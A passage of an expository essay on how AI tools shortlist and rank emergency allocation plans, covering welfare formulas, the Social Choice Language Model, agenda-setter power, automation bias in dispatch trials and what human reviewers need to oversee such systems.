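The region with 12 generators offers a simpler case, since its options are already on the table. Suppose the coordinator gives each of the 15 plans within 10 percent of the best total a score for each district, equal to the generators the district receives divided by the generators it can use. The plan (7, 2, 3) gives A seven of eight, B two of six and C three of four, so its scores are 0.88, 0.33 and 0.75. A weighted sum combines them:

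total = *w*\_A × *a*/8 + *w*\_B × *b*/6 + *w*\_C × *c*/4

Counting the people helped is a weighted sum of this kind. Filling all of A's need helps 800 people, filling B's helps 480 and filling C's helps 200, and these numbers are the weights. An official who counts people may not realize that she is weighting A's share four times as heavily as C's. Her weights select (8, 4, 0), while equal weights select (7, 2, 3).

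Some plans can't be alone in first place under any weights. Suppose residents believe that every district should get at least half of what it can use. Only (7, 3, 2) and (6, 4, 2) meet that standard. But (7, 3, 2) lies halfway between (8, 2, 2) and (6, 4, 2), so its total is always the average of theirs and can't beat both. Likewise, (6, 4, 2) lies halfway between (7, 2, 3) and (5, 6, 1), so it can't beat both of those.

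This is a practical problem because many people reason in thresholds. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems used for high-stakes decisions should reason as their users do. They cite interviews in which many people followed threshold rules that no weighted sum can represent. They also note that several systems for learning people's preferences assume a weighted sum without testing whether people think that way.

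A hard limit is an easy way to express the residents' standard, but it can rule out every plan when supplies are short, which is when the coordinator most needs guidance. For example, giving every district half of what it can use takes nine generators. If only eight work, no plan meets the limit, and the rule doesn't help her choose among them.

Simple sums also give a loss the same weight as a gain of the same size. De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, adopt the principle, held by many philosophers, that the reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason to provide a benefit of the same size. Suppose the generators are already running at A, B and C as (8, 4, 0), and the coordinator is considering moving some to C. If losses and gains in share count equally, the best move is to (7, 2, 3), which takes one generator from A and two from B. If a loss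 counts more than 1.2 times as much as a gain, but less than twice as much, (6, 4, 2) is better because it takes two from A and none from B. If a loss counts more than twice as much, she should leave the generators where they are.

Somebody therefore has to choose a number for the principle. De Fine Licht and Folland adjusted their number until it gave consistent results across standard philosophical examples, which is little help with generators. The same question is much more painful when a protocol requires taking a ventilator from a patient already using it.

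### The Social Choice Language Model

In the Decision-Language Model for health calls in India, a language model wrote the candidate objectives and also picked the winner. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that it chose unpredictably when a request contained two aims. Sometimes it strongly favoured one group. At other times it chose a candidate that another candidate beat on both aims. Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, takes the final choice away from the language model:

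1. A user types a request with several aims, such as giving priority to women with low incomes and to older women.
2. A language model writes and refines candidate reward functions as in the Decision-Language Model, four in each of five rounds, but all 20 candidates stay in the pool.
3. A scorer rates every candidate on each aim separately. In one version, a language model first writes a reward function for that aim alone, and a simulation measures how much of that reward the candidate earns compared with the standing policy. In a quicker version, a language model rates the match from 1 to 5.
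4. The user chooses a social welfare function, a formula that combines the scores of several groups or aims into one ranking. The program applies it and returns the top candidate.

The last step is ordinary arithmetic, so anyone with the scores can repeat it. Verma and colleagues use a family of formulas called the generalised *p*-mean:

welfare = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

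Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are an option's scores on *n* aims, and *p* is a number no greater than 1. With *p* = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, so it ranks options by the sum of their scores. Economists call this the utilitarian rule. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the *n*th root of the product of the scores, known as the Nash rule, and at minus infinity it becomes the lowest score, the egalitarian rule. A user can also weight each aim.

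### One list of plans, several winners

The same formulas can rank the 15 generator plans, using each district's share of usable generators as its score.

| What the coordinator maximises | Plan chosen (A, B, C) | Shares (A, B, C) | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People helped | (8, 4, 0) | 100%, 67%, 0% | 1,120 |
| Sum of the shares (*p* = 1) | (7, 2, 3) | 88%, 33%, 75% | 1,010 |
| Product of the shares (*p* = 0) | (6, 4, 2) | 75%, 67%, 50% | 1,020 |
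| Smallest share (*p* = −∞) | Tie: (7, 3, 2) and (6, 4, 2) | 88%, 50%, 50% and 75%, 67%, 50% | 1,040 and 1,020 |

The data and the list of plans are the same in every row, yet C gets zero, two or three generators depending on the formula, so choosing the formula is the value judgment. The sum favours C because C is small, so one generator raises its share by 25 percentage points, compared with 12.5 in A. The product rewards proportional gains, so raising a share from 25 to 50 percent counts as much as raising another from 50 to 100. Under the egalitarian rule, only the smallest share matters. The coordinator then has to break a tie, choosing (7, 3, 2) if she goes by people helped or (6, 4, 2) if she goes by the next-smallest share.

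As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the winning plan changes from (6, 4, 2) to (7, 2, 3) somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. Hardly anyone has a considered opinion about which of those values is right, but a resident can say whether A and C should each give up a generator so that B gets two more, which is the difference between the two plans. An emergency office that wanted public guidance on the formula would do better to show people pairs of plans than to ask them for a value of *p*.

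The margin also affects which plan is chosen. If the coordinator accepts only plans within 5 percent of the best total, the sum and the product both lead to (7, 4, 1). With no minimum number of people, the sum leads to (2, 6, 4), which helps 880 people, and the product leads to (4, 4, 4), which helps 920. A technician who sets the margin could therefore settle much of the outcome, even if the county spends weeks debating the formula.

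The product is zero whenever any district scores zero. Five of the 15 plans give C nothing, so all five tie at zero, although (7, 5, 0) helps 80 more people than (7, 4, 0). If the region had only two generators for its three districts, every plan would tie at zero. For negative values of *p*, a zero score would mean dividing by zero.

Verma and colleagues define the *p*-mean only for scores above zero, but their simulation scores measure the change from the standing policy. A candidate plan therefore scores zero for a group if it changes nothing for them, and below zero if it harms them. Because the product of two negative numbers is positive, a careless user who multiplies the groups' scores could choose a plan that harms both groups over one that helps both slightly.

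Analysts often deal with zeros by adding a constant to every score, but the constant can change the winner. Adding 0.1 to each share leaves (6, 4, 2) in first place. Adding 1 makes it tie with (7, 2, 3), and adding 2 puts (7, 2, 3) ahead. A safer method is to decide first, in words, whether a plan may leave a district with nothing when another plan would not, and then apply the formula to the remaining plans.

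### How well the separate selector worked

Verma and colleagues tested their system only in simulations, using data from ARMMAN, the non-profit that makes the health calls. Each simulation covered 2,100 women over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. The team combined 12 requests, each naming two groups to favour, with 15 versions of the problem. The women's characteristics and how their listening changed without a call came from ARMMAN's records. Real calls were too rare to measure their effect reliably, so the researchers invented those effects.

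The table shows the average change in engagement for the favoured groups, compared with the standing policy. Each group includes only women at the extreme level of a feature, such as the lowest income bracket.

| Method | Both groups' changes added together | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, single attempt | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Decision-Language Model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
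| Selector with simulation scores, sum | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Selector with simulation scores, product | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Selector with simulation scores, lowest score | +11.5% | +2.1% |
| Selector with language-model ratings, sum | +8.7% | −6.5% |
| Selector with language-model ratings, product | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| Selector with language-model ratings, lowest score | +8.2% | −1.6% |

The separate selector did much better than the language model choosing alone when it used simulation scores. When it used language-model ratings, only the lowest-score formula beat the Decision-Language Model on both measures, and the product formula did worse on both. Verma and colleagues say that the version with language-model ratings outperformed all their baselines, but these figures only partly support this claim. Much of the benefit seems to come from measuring what each candidate does, and a good formula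 can't make up for poor scores.

In this test, using the egalitarian rule with simulation scores reduced the combined gain by ten percentage points and left the worse-off group no better off than under the sum. One likely reason is that the selector used scores based on reward functions that a language model had written, while the test counted only women at the extreme levels. When the researchers widened each group to two levels, the egalitarian rule protected the worse-off group better, with a change of +0.3 percent compared with −1.2 percent for the sum.

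When the groups were widened to three levels, every method left the favoured groups with less combined engagement than the standing policy did. A health worker who typed "low income" and meant the lowest three of the seven income brackets in the records would, on average, have left the women she wanted to help worse off. A selector can't correct for this, because it scores options against the system's interpretation of her words.

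Another experiment gives the best argument for scoring values separately. Favouring one group can take calls away from others the user never mentioned. For instance, a request concerning low incomes can reduce calls to well-educated women. The researchers measured these side effects with a distance that grows as engagement moves between levels of a feature. When the prompt asked the Decision-Language Model to avoid side effects, they fell only from 0.30 to 0.28, and the favoured groups' gain disappeared. When the selector treated the same aim as a separate score, side effects fell from 0.32 to 0.10 and the favoured groups' gain rose slightly, from 13 to 15 percent. Writing a value into the prompt was a weak filter, at least for the older model they used, Google's Gemini Pro.

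The team also proved a limit on the damage that inaccurate scores can do. If every score is within a factor α of the truth, the welfare of the chosen candidate falls short of the best by at most

1 − α²

With α = 0.9, for example, the shortfall is at most 19 percent. This guarantee is loose, because under the product formula seven of the 15 generator plans come within 19 percent of the best, including (5, 6, 1), which gives C only one generator. The guarantee also covers only errors in the scores for stated aims, not the omission of an important aim.

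The method is fast enough for many emergencies. Producing 360 candidates for 18 requests took about three hours on a computer with an M1 chip, or ten minutes per request, mostly because of limits on how often the team could query the language model.

### Asking people what they value

The limits, weights or formula in each filter above have to come from somewhere. The county's medical rule came from a board vote. Researchers have also tried to collect values from the people an allocation affects, often by asking them to choose between two outcomes, which most people find easier than naming a weight. In WeBuildAI (Lee et al., 2019), people compared pairs of allocations that differed in fairness and efficiency, and the researchers trained a model on their answers. Freedman et al. (2020) similarly used people's choices to set weights for kidney exchange, in which patients with incompatible donors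 swap donors.

These projects give people affected by a rule a part in writing it. But a model trained only on people's choices doesn't learn their reasons. Keswani and colleagues name WeBuildAI among the systems that assume a weighted sum. If some participants reject any plan that leaves a district below half, while others simply give C a high weight, the model may not distinguish the two groups. It would then predict both groups' answers to ordinary questions well, but get the first group's answers wrong in a severe shortage, when the threshold matters.

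Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 people in the United States about AI for kidney allocation and self-driving cars. More than a quarter considered it essential that the system make the decision they would make with enough time and information, and more than half rated the ability to adjust its reasoning as essential or very desirable. A small online sample can't establish what the public wants, but the answers suggest people care about how a system weighs their values as well as whether it gets the right result.

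In most of this research, people judge options that somebody else produced. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* instead collects people's goals before generating the options. The researchers interviewed 11 stakeholders of a German university about their goals for the campus energy supply and chose a measure for each goal. They used those measures to guide a search for near-optimal plans, which found 691. They then ranked the plans by each stakeholder's preferences to show where people agreed and how far each could compromise.

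With this method, analysts in the generator region would ask the district nurse what she worries about before anyone runs the solver. If she mentioned homes with oxygen machines, someone could count those homes in each district, and the solver could be set to find plans that serve them. The *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* method still depends on whom the analysts interview, and it favours goals they can measure.

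AllotNet, which Nowak released on 15 November 2026, is meant to draw on a much wider public. Its survey is available in six languages, takes about 40 minutes, and presents 27 dilemmas in which the budget cannot cover everyone. The model estimates how each of eight types of participant weighs seven criteria, because Nowak fears that averaging across many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds.

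Nowak has so far trained the model only on answers from a synthetic population whose priorities he fixed in advance. The model recovered that population's ranking of the criteria exactly from 104 million answers. It passed all 16 planned checks, although he discloses that two are weaker than their titles suggest. The test is good evidence that the method can find existing priorities, but it is no evidence of what real people's priorities are. Before its launch, the survey collected 206 responses from 12 people in internal testing, which Nowak excluded.

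AllotNet's planner also makes a value judgment that isn't in the weights. The weights measure how much a household's needs matter, but the planner orders the queue by how much weighted need each dollar would remove. Suppose aid would remove twice as much need for a remote family as for a family in town, but would cost four times as much to deliver. The planner would then put the family in town first. That may be a sensible use of a small budget, but it might surprise a participant who thought she was helping to put the neediest first.

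### Giving a language model a set of values

An office could also skip the formula and tell a language model which values to apply. The kidney experiments gave models no such instructions. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested whether instructions can change a model's choices. They wrote 62 medical triage scenarios, each with answers that express a high or low level of one of six decision-maker attributes, including fairness, sticking to protocol, and moral desert, which means favouring people who have behaved well.

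The best model tested, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, gave the requested kind of answer about half the time without instructions and 76 to 80 percent of the time with them. The researchers then asked it repeatedly, under instructions for both the high and low levels of the attribute, and counted the answers for and against each choice. This raised the figure to 83 to 86 percent. Falcon, another model in the test, stayed below 50 percent even with this method.

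In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models and plain instructions. Four general-purpose models scored between 66 and 75 percent on average, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, did no better than one with 7 billion. Small differences mean little because each attribute had three to 21 scenarios. Current models may follow such instructions much more reliably.

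Even with a reliable model, the main difficulty would remain, because a setting can change who has to wait. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and, less severely, a person who tried to stop him. Without instructions, the model treated the thief first because of his injuries. Set to high moral desert, and given the same facts, it treated the other person first because of his greater "moral merit". Both explanations were fluent, so a relative who read only the explanation could not know that somebody had chosen the setting. A hospital using such a system would have to decide who may change the setting, and whether some settings should exist at all.

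### When people disagree about the formula

A county could ask its districts to vote instead of choosing a formula itself, but the chair may then be able to decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose districts A, B and C each have one vote and each prefers whichever plan gives it more generators. A and C prefer (8, 3, 1) to (7, 5, 0), A and B prefer (7, 5, 0) to (6, 4, 2), and B and C prefer (6, 4, 2) to (8, 3, 1), so each plan loses to one of the others. If the chair puts the first pair to a vote and matches the winner against the remaining plan, (6, 4, 2) wins. If she starts with (7, 5, 0) against (6, 4, 2), (8, 3, 1) wins.

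Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule removes every difficulty of this kind. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking while also meeting three requirements. If everyone prefers one plan to another, the group ranking must place it higher. The order of any two plans must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person should always get their way.

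The *p*-mean avoids the theorem because it uses the sizes of scores, not just their order. It counts half of what A can use the same as half of what C can use, which assumes that equal shares matter equally to people's lives. Half of B's usable generators might run a dialysis ward, while half of C's might light a car park. A formula can produce a consistent ranking only after somebody has accepted such comparisons, and people who reject them have no reason to accept the ranking.

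When analysis can't settle a conflict of values, *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (de Fine Licht, 2025) proposes dropping the clearly inferior options and then deliberating under fair conditions. The paper is about public agencies choosing among AI systems, but the procedure can also be used for allocation plans. First, the agency drops every option off the Pareto front, meaning any option that is worse than another on at least one value and better on none. It then drops options that do worse under every reasonable reading of a vague value such as fairness. A further test, from the economist Amartya Sen, keeps any option that is not clearly worse than another, so nobody has to prove that one option is the best.

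These tests can leave most of the plans in place. If the three districts' shares are the only values, the first test drops three of the 15 generator plans, the ones that leave a generator in the depot. Suppose instead that fairness could mean the sum of the shares, their product or the smallest share, and that the number of people helped also counts. If the coordinator drops a plan only when another does at least as well on all four measures and better on at least one, nine plans remain, including (8, 4, 0), (7, 2, 3) and (6, 4, 2), which people were already arguing about.

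De Fine Licht agrees that elimination is not enough, and he rejects picking at random among the remaining options, because important decisions need reasons that those affected can accept. The deliberation he proposes keeps Daniels and Sabin's four conditions of publicity, relevance, appeal and enforcement. It also requires the agency to include everyone with a stake, especially groups it has usually left out, and to help people who are not used to this kind of argument. The participants then vote, and the agency records the reasons for its trade-offs.

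The procedure still ends in a vote, so it can still produce a cycle in which each plan loses to another. Discussion is meant to change what people vote for. In the example, each representative considered only their own district's share. If B's representative learned that C's only clinic had no power, she might rank (6, 4, 2) first, and that plan would then beat both others in any voting order. But she might ignore the clinic, or C might have nobody on the panel to mention it. De Fine Licht supports his proposal with philosophical argument and an analysis of a Swedish employment agency's software, neither of which can show how often real panels would agree under pressure.

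Some evidence comes from aid programmes in which communities select the recipients. According to Nowak's summary of one study, this approach trades accuracy for legitimacy. A panel may therefore miss some of the poorest households that a formula would have found, but still produce a list that more people accept.

De Fine Licht would have elected officials and the public set general policy and front-line managers handle day-to-day conflicts. A county that followed this division could debate the formula, the margin and the treatment of zero scores before the next storm, using plans from past storms as test cases. It could leave ties to the staff on duty.

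## Does a person who picks from a machine's list really decide?

Software can cut the plans that pass the filters to a few, as in the storm-hit county, so staff on duty may never see the rest. An official who picks one of those few has made a choice, but somebody else may have settled most of the outcome before she saw the list. She may also accept the top plan without much thought, because a machine put it there and people are waiting.

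### The power to draw up the list

A person shown three plans can't pick a fourth. Suppose a technician once set the generator region's software to limit every plan to two convoys, to save drivers, and the setting is still on. Each convoy serves one district, so every plan leaves out at least one district. Of the 15 plans within 10 percent of the best total, only five serve fewer than three districts, and all five leave out C. The coordinator's screen shows the best three of those five, so the coordinator can't choose a plan that serves C.

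| Plan (A, B, C) | People helped |
|---|---|
| (8, 4, 0) | 1,120 |
| (7, 5, 0) | 1,100 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 1,080 |

None of the plans on the coordinator's list sends a generator to C, although the list looks varied and she could spend half an hour weighing A's needs against B's. The setting removed ten plans, all of which serve C. The best of them, (8, 3, 1), helps 1,090 people, more than the third plan on her screen. The technician had no view about C and the coordinator never considered it, so C gets no generator even though nobody decided that it shouldn't.

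*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes how much power comes with making the proposals. In its model, an official such as a school superintendent, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If a majority rejects it, a fallback budget fixed by law takes effect. The agenda setter wants the largest budget that will pass.

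Suppose the median voter would like to spend $50,000, and dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is $40,000, she will accept anything up to $60,000, which is no further from her ideal. If the fallback is zero, she will accept up to $100,000. With voters like her, the setter can obtain

highest budget that passes = 2*m* − *q*

where *m* is the median voter's ideal budget and *q* is a fallback below it. The exact formula needs the assumption about her dislikes, but Romer and Rosenthal proved a more general pattern without it. The worse the fallback, the more the setter gains from controlling the proposal.

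Voters can therefore be better off when the official may spend some money without asking them. An automatic $40,000 removes the threat of having no school, so the official can get only $60,000 from them instead of $100,000.

In an emergency, the fallback is often that nothing happens. While the coordinator hesitates, all 12 generators sit unused in the depot. Even if she cares a great deal about C, (8, 4, 0) is much better than that, so she will probably approve it. She would be in a stronger position if the region had a standing plan, such as sending four generators to each district unless she chooses otherwise by a set hour. That plan helps only 920 people, but it gives C everything it can use, and she could reject a list that leaves C out without leaving the generators idle.

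Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". For example, it assumes that the setter knows what every voter wants. A technician who sets a convoy limit doesn't know this and may have no preferred outcome, and a coordinator can phone him and ask him to remove the limit. The formula therefore can't predict what happens in an operations centre. The point about fallbacks still applies there, because anyone who can't risk rejecting every plan has to take the best one on offer.

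### Why people go along with a suggestion

Even a complete list doesn't guarantee a considered choice. A coordinator may accept the machine's advice without enough checking, which is called automation bias, or stay too close to the first figure or option they see, which is called anchoring. A coordinator who anchors on (8, 4, 0), for example, may treat it as the normal plan and demand a special reason for any other.

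These tendencies matter because many policies rely on human oversight, in which people monitor, correct, override or stop a system. Researchers doubted such oversight well before the current systems appeared. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) traces several of these doubts. It cites Green and Chen (2019) for the finding that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases, and Green (2022) for the point that in some settings no human could do the overseeing. Its evidence that overseers miss wrong outputs or fail to step in effectively includes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Green's objection is the most difficult for policymakers, because requiring a human reviewer achieves very little where nobody could do the reviewing.

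How often studies find automation bias depends heavily on whom they test. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check the advice. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, as did three that found much weaker evidence of it. The survey therefore suggests that much of the effect in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly.

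This is encouraging for hospitals and dispatch centres, where staff know their work and care about the result. It is less encouraging for a county official who cares just as much but allocates generators only once every few years, and so is hardly an expert in the task.

Lack of time makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes anchoring experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. Participants disagreed with an AI's wrong predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds, and 67 percent when they had 25. Even with the extra time, they accepted about a third of the wrong predictions.

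*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a more mixed result from computational pathology, in which software helps people interpret tissue samples. Contrary to what the researchers expected, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though they say this may be due to how they simulated the pressure. Time pressure did seem to make the consequences worse when people followed wrong advice, but it reduced overall performance less when people had the AI's help than when they worked alone. A hospital that banned such a tool to prevent automation bias might therefore end up with more mistakes during a rush. Automation bias also did not appear to be the main bias in the study.

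### Dispatching the next free ambulance

Evidence from real shortages is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (2026), a scoping review, includes five studies of dispatch support, only one of them a randomised trial. The review's description of that trial matches the Swedish trial that Spangler, Morelli and colleagues report in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (2026).

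The trial ran at two dispatch centres between February 2021 and December 2024. It covered 1,245 shortages in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting when an ambulance came free. A dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button to compare them. The system randomly either marked the patient with the highest predicted risk or showed nothing. In both cases the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then sent the ambulance.

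Spangler and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the patient who got the ambulance turned out to have the most worrying vital signs, or tied for them. They calculated the last two rows of the table after the trial.

| Who chose the patient | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the risk scores | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the risk scores | 68.3% |
| The tool when it was confident, otherwise the dispatchers | 71.8% |
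| The tool every time | 72.2% |

The difference between dispatchers with and without the scores is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues warn that the random seed used to fill in missing measurements could determine whether the result is significant. They also stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases.

The evidence that the tool influenced dispatchers is much clearer. They chose its top-rated patient in 54.0 percent of cases when they couldn't see its ratings and in 80.9 percent when they could. The median time from comparison to dispatch also fell, from 202 seconds to 96. Dispatchers who saw the ratings still chose a different patient about one time in five, so they were not simply approving whatever the tool marked.

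A human decision is not safer by default. The first two rows of the table show that trained dispatchers and nurses, working without the tool, did only about seven percentage points better than chance. Spangler and colleagues note that patients are hard to assess over the telephone and that vital signs may not capture everything that makes an ambulance urgent, but people still clearly make many mistakes on their own. They also get tired, and Nowak's evidence on group favouritism suggests they may prefer people like themselves.

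Dispatchers overruled the tool in about 126 of the 660 cases in which they could see its rating. They would have made about 26 more correct choices if they had followed it every time, so a person's override isn't automatically a safeguard. Because these were low-priority patients, the trial can't show how many people in greater danger would die from such errors.

Dispatchers also followed the tool almost equally often whether a coloured marker showed high or low confidence in its rating, at 81.7 and 80.3 percent, although the tool was less accurate when confidence was low. Its top patient was the right one in 78.5 percent of the high-confidence cases and 67.4 percent of the low-confidence ones.

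However, the trial left out the cases in which a person was most likely to know better than the tool. Dispatchers first excluded shortages in which the patients' locations affected the choice, or in which a patient was outdoors and at risk of hypothermia or already had medical staff beside them. Those decisions drew on facts outside the medical risk score, and nobody evaluated them. So the advice to follow the tool more often applies only after a person has removed the cases it isn't equipped to judge.

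An earlier Danish trial shows that staff can also ignore useful advice. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a program that listened for signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls from September 2018 to the end of 2019. When it identified a possible arrest, the system randomly either alerted the dispatcher or gave no alert. According to Spangler and colleagues, the alerts had no effect, which the Danish team attributed to dispatchers not acting on them. The analysis excluded false alarms, but dispatchers would have received those too, which may have given them reason to be wary.

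### When a shorter list helps

Restricting people's choices can even improve the result. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,600 people recruited online played a firefighting game. The player puts out one burning square at a time on a map of 100 squares while the fire spreads at random. An AI agent scores every burning square, and the player may choose only among those scoring within a set margin of the best. The widest margin allows any burning square, and narrowing it removes options until the agent in effect makes the choice.

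When the margin was about a tenth of the full range, players with the shortlist did about 30 percent better than those with a free choice. They also did 2.3 percent better than the agent alone, even though the agent easily beat unaided players. The shortlist prevented people's worst moves and left them enough choice to correct some of the agent's mistakes. Players also didn't have to judge when to trust the agent, which the Swedish dispatchers found difficult.

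The game's margin works much like the 10 percent rule for generator plans, but everybody in the game wanted to save as many squares as possible. If a square had contained a village that the agent's scores didn't count, the margin could have stopped a player from saving it. Straitouri and colleagues call the task a toy and say that high-stakes uses would need to account for safety and fairness.

A shortlist is therefore easiest to defend when people agree on the aim and the program measures it well. Human review helps most when the reviewer has information the program lacks, such as that a patient is lying in the snow, and tends to do harm when she has much the same facts as the program but uses them less consistently. When people disagree about the aim, accuracy can't settle the disagreement. A coordinator who picks (7, 3, 2) over (8, 4, 0) so that C gets two generators helps 80 fewer people,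 but that isn't a mistake that better calibration would prevent.

### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues argue that a reviewer can do her job only if she has information, competence, time and the power to refuse. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy. They applied it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, so it rests on argument rather than experiment.

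The reviewer needs the relevant information early enough to act on it, on a screen that makes it easy to notice. The coordinator with three plans lacks this because nothing on her screen shows that a convoy limit has removed district C. She also needs the competence to interpret what she sees. Someone who knows the region would probably wonder about C, but a relief coordinator sent from elsewhere might assume that C still had power.

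Employers partly control how much time staff have to decide. A dispatcher who has to choose within two minutes can't investigate how the program reached its rating, so someone has to do that on another day. Gaube and colleagues also warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. If an agency measures its coordinators by how fast they approve plans, they may well approve nearly all of them.

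The power to refuse includes both permission and a practical alternative. A coordinator may have every right to reject the list, but if the software gives her no way to enter her own plan, rejecting it only leaves the generators in the depot. Gaube and colleagues call it an illusion of control when an organisation gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so. (Whom the law then blames is a separate question, as is which office should do the choosing.)

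Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a check to the other. The generator region could have the same problem if the technician assumes the coordinator looks for missing districts and the coordinator assumes the software does.

### Changing what the chooser sees

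One remedy is for people to make up their own minds before they see the machine's advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 American emergency medical clinicians, cites research showing that people rely more on an AI's suggestions when they have had little time to look at the situation first. They follow the suggestions less blindly when they have enough time to decide afterwards.

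Making a full decision first takes time, however. The Swedish dispatchers' median time was almost two minutes longer when they worked without the scores. Deciding first can also entrench a poor judgment, a serious drawback in a task where unaided people do little better than chance. A quicker alternative is to write down only the aims. If the coordinator notes "every district gets something" before opening the list, she will quickly see that all three plans fail to meet that aim.

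Software could also show what it has discarded and why. Under the three plans, it could add one line saying that the two-convoy limit removed ten plans, all serving C, the best of which helps 1,090 people. The coordinator would then know what is lost because of the limit and which setting to question. A longer account of how the program works might be less useful. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that explanations and transparency have limited effect and don't guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably. Swedish dispatchers also made almost no use of the confidence marker, although it was accurate and visible. Explanations did help in the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, but they were combined with a rule that gave people more time when the AI was less confident.

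No display can list plans that the program never generated, such as driving the dialysis patients to another hospital.

The software could also make the options deliberately different by showing, for each district, the near-optimal plan that gives it the most generators, breaking ties by the number of people helped. The coordinator would then see (8, 4, 0) for A, (6, 6, 0) for B and (8, 1, 3) for C. This list is fairer to C than the original one, but it omits the more even plans (7, 3, 2) and (6, 4, 2), so helping C seems to mean abandoning B. Whoever defines "different" can therefore still make helping one district seem to require a larger sacrifice from the others than it does.

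The order of the plans may also matter if officials anchor on the first one. Shuffling the plans would keep the same district from benefiting every time, but a hurried official might still favour whichever plan came first.

### Asking for another list

A coordinator who dislikes all the options could ask for new ones. Ji, Hu and colleagues built this into a system for directing rescue drones, described in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025). A language model proposes a plan and shows the operator a summary, its reasoning and the code the drones would run. The drones don't move until the operator approves a plan, and if the operator rejects one, the objection becomes a constraint on the next.

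Ten operators each tried this system and three other methods in ten simulated disasters, for a total of 400 trials. Compared with traditional command interfaces, the system cut the time to complete a task by about 64 percent and raised the success rate by 7 percent. These results measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the right to reject a plan contributed. Ji and colleagues claim that requiring confirmation completely removes the risk of the language model introducing errors during execution. But if an operator approves a faulty plan, the drones will carry it out exactly, including its faults.

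A single coordinator who asks again loses only time, provided she can go back to the earlier plans. A committee that asks again risks more. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a group that votes on a series of proposals, all made by one agenda setter who can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote. It proves that the setter always gets her favourite outcome if there are enough rounds before a known final vote and if, for every outcome except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. This holds even when the voters foresee every move.

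The generator region can meet both conditions if it uses the three plans that each lose a vote to one of the others. Suppose the districts vote as before, and the person who runs the software and proposes the plans favours B. The plan (8, 3, 1) will stand unless the districts vote to replace it, and the only alternatives are (6, 4, 2) and (7, 5, 0).

If there is time for one proposal, the setter offers (6, 4, 2). B and C vote for it, and C gets two generators. If there is time for two, she offers (6, 4, 2) and then (7, 5, 0). A and B support the second proposal because each gets one more generator. A expects this, so it votes for the first proposal too, even though it would lose two generators under that plan alone. If A helped to defeat the first proposal, the setter would offer (6, 4, 2) again in the last round, B and C would pass it, and A would end up with six generators instead of seven.

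The final result is (7, 5, 0). C loses both of its generators because of the extra round of proposals, even though such a round seems to protect the voters. A and C would both have preferred the original plan.

This result depends on one person making all the proposals by a deadline. In their review of earlier work, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues report that a setter has much less power when the group can reopen the question indefinitely, but that is rarely possible in an emergency. Letting each district propose its own plans is more practical, and it removes the monopoly that the proof relies on.

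### Override records and drills

Agencies can also record how often their staff overrule a tool, but the rate is hard to interpret. Staff who never overrule a tool may be careless, or the tool may be right every time. The Swedish dispatchers' overrides did more harm than good, but only the patients' vital signs showed this. The override rate of 19 percent could have been mistaken for a sign of healthy independence.

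A useful record would therefore include what happened after each decision, whether or not the official followed the advice. It would also show whether officials overrode the program most often where it was least reliable. Somebody could then look for patterns across many cases and change the system, the training or the task, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. This can reveal problems that a dispatcher could not see from a single call.

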